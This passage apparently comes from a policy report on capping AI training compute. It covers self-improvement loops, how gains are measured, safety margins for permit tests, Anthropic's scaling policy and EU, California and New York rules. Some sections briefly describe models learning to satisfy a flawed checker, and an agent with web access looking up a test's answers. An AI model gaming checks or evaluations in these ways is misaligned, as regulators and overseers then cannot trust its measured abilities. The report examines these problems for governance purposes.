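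Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and named it expert iteration. Their experiments with Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, show the value of a single round. They trained a network to imitate a search program that simulated 10,000 games per move. The network on its own then won 87 of 162 games against that program. A new search guided by the network beat the old search in 97% of games, although consulting the network halved its speed. With twice as many simulations, the old search would have beaten its original version in only 56% of games.

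### From games to language models

Unlike Go, most useful tasks have no rules that determine whether the model has succeeded. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a version of the loop for tasks that nobody can score. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, so in the next round the person can ask it harder subquestions.

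They tested this on simple algorithmic tasks, using a fixed program instead of a person. One task was to work out where an item ends up when the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 repetitions can be split into two questions about 32. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It is unclear whether people could split up real problems this way, such as choosing an economic policy.

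Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using problems with known answers:

1. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the successful chains, with the hints removed.
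5. The new model attempts every problem again, and the cycle continues until scores stop rising.

Without the third step, the loop stalled once the model solved no new problems, because it could not learn from its failures. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Before training, the model added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums right on numbers of up to five digits.

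Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which produced today's reasoning models, joins data generation and training in a single loop, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. In GRPO, the method mentioned earlier, each attempt in a group gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and the training program computes:

advantage = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore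 contribute nothing to the update, although a developer would most like the model to learn those.

### What one round can gain

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, it solves 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of them. If training on the successes raises the chance per attempt to 40%, ten attempts per problem then solve 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%, and in the next round the model can train on successes from nearly every problem.

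This result depends mostly on the assumption that all the problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model has a 40% chance on a quarter of the problems and no chance on the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but ten attempts solve only 25%. Perfect training on those successes would raise the single-attempt score to 25%, and it would stay there unless what the model learned also helped with the other problems. The example also assumes that the attempts are independent, the checker is reliable, and the model learns methods it can use on new problems instead of memorising answers.

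A real model falls between the two cases. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored exactly 10% on a single attempt and solved 30% of the problems within 16 attempts. If the problems had been equally difficult for it, 16 attempts would have solved 81%. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score to 19.3% and coverage with 16 attempts to 40%. This gain is useful, but coverage remained far below the near-complete level in the first example.

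### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one run, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of those, at least one correct attempt also had sound reasoning.

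Greater reliability alone could still matter a lot under a cap. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and every trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the share of problems the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts. If better training closed that gap, a user could get in one attempt, without a checker, what now takes 256 attempts and a perfect checker.

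Zhang and colleagues found more evidence that the original model already has most of the skill. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The holder of a capped model could do that with ordinary software, but the full substitution needs the trained model. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, likewise argues that post-training mostly brings out behaviour that pre-training put there.

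*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple steps more reliable and combining them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 35% of the time. It can now solve a problem that was out of practical reach, without having learned any new step. On this view, ability and reliability differ largely in degree.

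Cai and colleagues showed that a small amount of distillation can extend coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage with 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points across five models. The researchers then added distillation before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. A teacher supplied solutions to 20 problems per round, half of them hard for the model and half just beyond its reach in 256 attempts. Coverage ended 9.8 points above that of the original models.

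The strongest capped model would have no stronger model to teach it. Its developer could use human solutions, give the model hints as in STaR, or use more inference. A problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will usually produce no successes in a group of eight attempts, but 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success to train on. The experiments on both sides used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so the balance between ability and reliability could differ in frontier models.

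### The shortage of checkers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists signals that can serve as an automatic reward, including correct answers, software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. Most of these suit mathematics, programming and some engineering. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially rare when a model has had little exposure to a field, so the loop is slowest to start in unfamiliar fields. Each new simulator or testing program would extend the loop to another field, if the cap allowed the training.

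For other tasks, a person or another model has to judge the output. Ord suggests that a developer could generate many essays, put them through several rounds of editing and keep the most original and insightful ones. Training would then reward whatever impresses the judge, which may not be good writing. Some results, such as the effect of an economic policy on growth, also take years to appear.

A flawed checker does more damage in training than in choosing a single answer. In the earlier example, 0.1% of attempts at a hard problem are right, and the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. About ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are therefore wrong, so the update mostly teaches the model to make mistakes the checker accepts. Even a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. On a five-option question like those in STaR, a random guess is right one time in five. *Outcome Rewards Do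 Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not ensure that its written reasoning supports them.

### Model collapse

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also make the output less varied and, without a good checker, less accurate. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose a model uses an unusual but correct method in 1% of its answers, and each new version trains only on 100 answers from the version before. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 answers contain no example of the method, in which case it is lost permanently. Even if every version exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, the method has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing through random sampling alone.

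A checker does not prevent this, because it removes wrong answers without protecting rare correct ones. Reinforcement learning seems to cause a milder loss of the same kind. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the original model began in an average of 15.6 different ways, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Yue and colleagues measured a fall in coverage that fits this pattern, although making the trained model's output more random did not restore its coverage.

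Keeping the original data in every training set prevents the loss in the example, because the rare method stays in the data. Some versions of the loop have similar safeguards. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round, so changes to the weights did not accumulate. Anthony and colleagues describe a version that pools the data from all earlier rounds. An outside standard of success also matters. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of its own games because the rules of Go, not the network's own evaluation, determined who won each game.

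These measures make repeated rounds safer, but they do not show how much a language model could improve. Ord thinks the loop might make a model far more capable, but he warns that the gains might soon level off, or that the loop might need ever larger models or take too long per round.

### Which computation counts as training?

Much of the computation in this loop takes the form of inference, because the model is writing attempts. By the count in the first section, a cap that covered only the weight updates in reinforcement learning would include 60% of the total.

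That assumes every attempt goes into an update. A developer who trains only on successes generates far more text than the model learns from. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains once on 10 billion tokens of accepted answers, and that accepted and rejected answers are equally long. Leaving out the reference copy and the checker, the computation is:

| Share of attempts accepted | Updates (FLOP) | Generation (FLOP) | Updates as share of total |
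|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²² | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |

In the last row, generation alone exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Miotti's draft treaty bans a model, while the updates use less than half a percent of that amount. Developers would tend to move down the table over time, because each round leaves the problems the model rarely solves.

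Game-playing programs had the same imbalance. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train its network. Anthony and colleagues note that many machines with slow connections can share the work of generating data. A developer could therefore generate attempts in many places and update the weights at a much smaller site.

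The counting rule matters more as this kind of training grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total.

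Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computation used for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training computation to matching it in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than a year. If reinforcement learning used as much computation as pre-training, a cap that counted only weight updates would leave out a fifth of the total.

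There is a good case for counting generation toward the cap, since the attempts make the new weights better. If generation didn't count, a developer near the limit could use as much compute as it liked to find better examples, then train on them with the compute it had left under the cap. Rejected attempts would have to count too, because if one attempt in 100 passes, counting only the accepted ones would miss 99% of the generation.

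Attempts made for customers are harder to classify. A company that sells a coding agent may have millions of records showing which attempts passed their tests, perhaps generated before anybody thought of training on them. If the company later trains on these records, counting all the compute used to produce them could reclassify years of ordinary service as training. Exempting that compute would give the companies with the most customers a large supply of training data whose production doesn't count toward the cap. It would also encourage developers to run their own experiments as a customer service. A sensible rule would count all attempts that a developer generates to select training data, and treat customer records separately.

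Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. If that compute were counted, a small model trained on data from a model above the limit would also exceed the limit from its first training example.

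## Measuring the total gain and setting a safety margin

A regulator considering a permit has to judge how much all these routes could add in total. The published results are hard to combine because a 20-point gain on a set of puzzle games and a 12-point gain on questions about documents have no common unit. Researchers therefore convert each improvement into the extra training that would have produced the same gain.

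### Compute-equivalent gain

A technique has a compute-equivalent gain of k if a model with it performs like a model trained with k times the compute without it. Write P(C) for the score of a model trained with C FLOP, and P*(C) for its score with the technique. Then k is the number that satisfies:

P*(C) = P(k × C)

A technique with a gain of 10 on some task lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do that task as well as a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without the technique. The first figure is the limit in Miotti's draft treaty, and the second is the EU's threshold.

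In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure and estimated it for five kinds of techniques. They used published results rather than running experiments, looking for cases where a small model that used a technique beat a larger model that didn't. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

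| Kind | Technique | Gain, on the best-suited tests | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 | none | 80 |
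| Solution selection | A trained verifier picks from 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data generation | Training on the model's own checked solutions | over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Data generation | Training on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Epoch AI published a summary under the same title. Its headline result, which describes some of the techniques, is a gain of 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training cost. Its list of results gives a typical gain of 5 to 30 times, for a one-time cost that is always below 10% of the training cost and often below 0.1%.

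Only the two prompting methods and the agent in the table need no training, so a strict deployment-only permit would clearly allow only those three. They are also among the techniques that take more compute to run. Extra inference alone can produce a large gain where answers are easy to check. Davidson and colleagues describe a small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, that could write a million candidate programs per problem. It beat a version trained with about 100 times as much compute that could write only a thousand.

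### Where the measure breaks down

The gain depends on the task. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on facts and arithmetic and over 7 on another set of questions, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool. More training tends to help with most tasks at once, so a model with a gain of 10 in arithmetic is not equivalent to a model with ten times the training. A regulator would therefore need a separate figure for each dangerous capability.

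Many of the estimates are also fragile. When Davidson and colleagues had no suitable pair of models, they assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points, s, for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a technique adds g points, its gain is then:

k = 10^(g/s)

On one question-answering test, the search agent in the table scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with perhaps ten times the training compute. At that rate, a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the 15-point figure comes from only two models. If it had been 20, the multiple would have been about 90, and if it had been 10, nearly 8,000.

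The formula also gives absurd results when s is close to zero, because if extra training hardly improves a test score, almost any technique that does improve it will appear to have an enormous gain. On the MATH benchmark, the method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of specialised training data and majority voting. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these values as implausible.

In other cases k doesn't exist, because no amount of training lets a model run a program without a tool for doing so, or know about events after its training data ended. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents, including one that planned chemical syntheses and controlled laboratory equipment, though a regulator would worry a great deal about agents like that. For such tasks it makes more sense to measure how often the whole system succeeds, and to compare scaffolds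 on that basis.

### Combining gains

Suppose two techniques each have a gain of 5 on the same task. If their effects are independent, the gains multiply to 25. If both correct the same weakness, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 5. If the second still doubles the effective training when added to the first, the total is 10. Telling a reasoning model to think step by step is an example of nearly complete overlap, because the model already does so. Some techniques may also depend on each other. For example, a long log is of little use to an agent that can't search it.

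Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains usually fall well below the product of the individual gains, but found too few studies to test this. The uncertainty grows quickly with the number of techniques. Ten techniques with a fivefold gain each could produce a total gain anywhere from 5 times to almost 10 million times. Testers can't estimate the total by multiplying the individual gains, so they have to combine all the techniques and measure the result. This only works for techniques that already exist.

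### Later estimates and a forecast

The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3, and developers have since built several of the techniques into training. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they used data from more recent models.

The best-known later estimate is for early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, so someone who had GPT-4o and was under a strict training cap could not have obtained all of it. By Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, about 25 times as much inference compute would bring a similar gain on hard science questions. Nobody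 seems to have repeated the broad survey with the agents of 2026.

Controlled experiments would give better figures. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes training a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, with and without each advance in training methods and comparing the compute needed to reach the same error. Some advances, such as layer normalisation, helped at every size, while the researchers expected others to depend on scale. Gains from prompts and scaffolds can also depend on scale. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, so a gain measured on a small model may be too low for the model that a permit covers.

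A permit also depends on gains that nobody has found yet. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast the compute-equivalent gain rises over time. They wrote it for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, because a model whose weights have been published or stolen keeps improving as people add techniques to it. They call their rates very rough and say the work, which they published early to attract comments, contains a lot of guesswork. They mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They want experiments on how well techniques combine, and tests of dangerous capabilities themselves instead of averages over ordinary tasks.

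Past gains may also be a poor guide to gains under a training cap. Scher points out that developers replace a base model after a little under a year and a flagship version after a few months, so they have little reason to spend years getting the most out of a single model. His example is the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years. Most people he knows of would call this false, but nobody can show that it is. A training cap would set up roughly this experiment. Forecasts based on past gains could therefore be too low, or too high if the easiest improvements came first.

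### What a permit test needs

A test on the day a permit is issued shows what a model can do with the techniques its testers know and use. The weights then stay the same while scaffolds and checkers improve and prices fall. Davidson and colleagues conclude that testers should treat any such result as a lower bound. A useful permit test would therefore need strong elicitation, a margin for later improvements, and a date or event that triggers a new test.

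Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a fixed model. Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability, as shown by the earlier results with small token budgets and poor memory settings. Testers should try several good scaffolds and keep raising the budget until the score stops rising or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could pay. They also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal scores zero whether or not the model has the skill.

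The permit would forbid the holder to fine-tune the model, but a thief would ignore the permit. If the weights could leak, testers should fine-tune a copy to measure how capable a thief could make it, and the cap would need an exemption for this testing.

The margin is the distance between the test result and the level that the regulator considers dangerous. Suppose new techniques multiply the gain on a dangerous task by g each year, and the regulator repeats the test every T years. The margin then has to be at least g^T:

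| Growth in gain per year | Test every 6 months | Test every year | Test every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 times | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |

Suppose the regulator considers a model dangerous once it is as good at attacking computer networks as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below that threshold by a factor of 4. At illustrative growth rates, that margin would last two years if the gain doubled every year, but only about ten months if it grew fivefold every year. More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, so fewer harmless models would fail.

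The table assumes steady growth. A single technique with a gain of 10 would use up most of these margins as soon as it was published, and a fixed schedule can't account for that. The permit therefore also needs a trigger based on events. A regulator could keep a small, cheap set of tests, run it on the permitted model with each notable new scaffold, and order a full test if the score rose by more than a set amount.

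Most regulators would find it hard to say which dangerous ability corresponds to 10²⁶ FLOP. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* treats the practical meaning of a tenfold increase as speculative, even for specialists. Davidson and colleagues suggest putting the safety margin into the pass mark for dangerous tasks instead. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, by the coverage formula.

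### Anthropic's changing rules

AI companies have already tried some of these measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and required stronger safeguards when a model reached one.

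The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the testing rules changed. The original policy called for testing every three months, with 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped both figures. It explained that testing every three months had meant prioritising frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer should be.

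Anthropic (2026) also lists on its policy page where it had failed to meet the original rules. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. An employee who had worked on the policy later corrected this in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. In that case, the wide margin allowed for poor testing as well as future techniques.

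By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), either of two events could trigger a full assessment of a new or existing model:

- a fourfold rise in effective compute, measured on automated tests in risky fields;
- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds.

Effective compute applies the idea of compute-equivalent gain to a whole model, counting better algorithms as well as more FLOP. Anthropic based its six-month rule on calendar time because it had no metric for how much the new techniques added. For a capped model, that rule would trigger most reassessments, since further training is ruled out.

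Anthropic's assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

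Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the fixed triggers with Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It presents evidence of what the models can do, describes the safeguards in place, and gives the company's argument that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy has no fixed growth factor or numerical buffer.

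Version 3.4, the July revision, keeps this schedule. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. If someone published a much better scaffold for a model already on sale, Anthropic would usually not analyse the new risk until its next regular report. This gap is minor while new models appear every few months. Under a cap, old models with new scaffolds would be the main source of new risk, so a permit should also require a new analysis when a much better scaffold is published.

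GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also thinks the value of the change will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Anthropic explains in version 3.0 that it cannot commit to the strictest measures alone while competitors carry on without them. A regulator does not have this constraint, because a permit condition would bind every holder.

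### Can anyone justify a particular margin?

Safety margins can be criticized as guesses, and Anthropic's experience supports that criticism. The company chose a factor of six, found it couldn't test for it, and dropped it. Lifland and colleagues could not produce a reliable growth rate either. Even a model's present abilities are becoming harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. A regulator who sets a margin on such evidence may ban useful models that would never have become dangerous, or give people false confidence in the ones that pass.

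But a permit without a margin also relies on a guess that nobody will find a better way to use the model. The evidence on prompts, scaffolds and inference compute makes this the least plausible guess. A rough margin of 3 or 5 would probably be closer to the truth, even if nobody can defend the exact figure.

Repeated testing would also improve the guess. If a regulator tests the same weights every six months with the best techniques of the time, any rise in the score beyond chance variation comes from new techniques and larger budgets. After a few rounds, the regulator would have a measured growth rate for that capability, which Lifland and colleagues lacked. Because the weights are frozen, the model can't learn the test questions through later training, but an agent with web access might look up the answers, so testers would have to keep the answers private.

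This reply works best when a mistake can be corrected. If a company runs the model on its own servers, a bad result can lead to tighter limits or withdrawal. Davidson and colleagues note that closely monitoring how customers use a model reduces the need for a buffer. Nobody can recall published weights, so a permit to publish them needs a margin wide enough for every technique that people might find while the model remains useful, and nobody can say on present evidence how wide that is.

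## What laws and draft treaties count towards a training cap

Safety margins and repeat tests help only with models that a law covers. Existing AI laws cover models mainly on the basis of training compute, so which models they cover depends on which computation a developer has to count. The laws of the European Union, California and New York impose duties rather than a cap, but anyone drafting a cap would probably start from their definitions. Those definitions differ in how they treat synthetic data, fine-tuning and distillation.

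### The European Union

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), this includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

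Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. If a developer trains on synthetic data that the public can't access, the forward passes that produced it count, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. In the earlier example of a model that trained on one attempt in a hundred, this rule includes the 97% of the computation that a count of weight updates would miss.

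Developers can leave out the computation for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- training a parent model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers;
- evaluations, and experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them.

The EU excludes the training of parent models, which settles, for its rules, Epoch AI's question about small models that learn from a large one. A company that fine-tuned a student model on unpublished answers from R1 would count the computation R1 used to generate them, but none of R1's own training. If the answers were public before the company trained on them, it could apparently leave out the computation used to generate them too. This hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that only triggers duties, but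 under a strict cap, developers could publish their synthetic data to avoid counting the computation used to generate it.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. A provider's distilled version of its own model may therefore count as the same model, with the same obligations.

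The rule is more lenient when somebody else modifies a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another's model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a student model of that size used about 1/250 of the threshold.

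Inference after deployment doesn't count towards the threshold, and neither do prompts and scaffolds that customers develop. An automated prompt search before release might fall under the general rule, but it would add too little computation to matter.

The Act can also cover a model that has improved without training, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Providers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the code of practice for these providers requires them to take inference compute into account.

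Ord also argues that the threshold brings oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could repeatedly train a model on its own best answers without outsiders knowing how capable it had become. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo concludes that the Act also covers systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. But the paper finds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference.

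### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into pre-training and several rounds of post-training.

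The definition contains no rule on synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts as part of training, so the compute used to generate them probably counts. But a developer who first generated a large set of solutions and later fine-tuned a model on them could argue that only the fine-tuning counts. Ord notes that regulators can switch to thresholds based on capability under the EU's Act but not under SB 53. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations therefore stays outside SB 53 even if a new scaffold makes it much more capable.

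New York's RAISE Act, as the governor originally signed it in December 2025, covered both models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million and models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under that version as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that a distilled model was covered only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

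Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, and aligned the definition of a frontier model with California's. The main duties now fall on developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

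The original clause would have covered a student model because of its teacher, however little compute the student needed. None of the three laws now does this. The $5 million minimum would have limited the clause's effect, though. Even at $10 per chip-hour, the 5,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used to create its fine-tuning data would have cost $50,000, or 1% of the minimum.

### A worked-out cap

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a real cap, and it lets people keep running old models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and they published the draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same three thresholds:

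| FLOP in one training run | New model | Model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report | No report |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | Ban |

Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant for old models, although its literal wording also covers new ones. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the ones with open weights, but they can try to prevent large modifications to them.

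A developer who wants to exceed 10²² FLOP must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The margin allows for some improvement in training methods, which has historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. If that rate continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP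 could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds in response. In urgent cases, its changes could take effect immediately for up to 30 days. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

### Which routes the draft allows

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, by gradients or by another method of search or learning. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. A separate definition covers the "methods used to create frontier models", which include data generation and post-training. It excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

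Applied to the routes in this report, these definitions give the following results for a model that predates the agreement, or for a student trained on its outputs:

| Route | What counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Nothing | None |
| Better prompts, tools and memory | Nothing | None |
| Automated search for prompts and scaffolds | Nothing, unless it also trains a model | None |
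| Distillation into an old open model | The student's training | 10²³ FLOP |
| Distillation into a new model | The student's training | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training on the results of extra inference | Weight updates, and perhaps the attempts | 10²³ FLOP |

None of the methods that leave the weights unchanged count as training. That includes automated prompt search. The definition of training mentions methods of search, but only those that optimise parameters, and the exclusion of prompting implies that a prompt isn't a parameter. Training an adapter would count, because it optimises new parameters.

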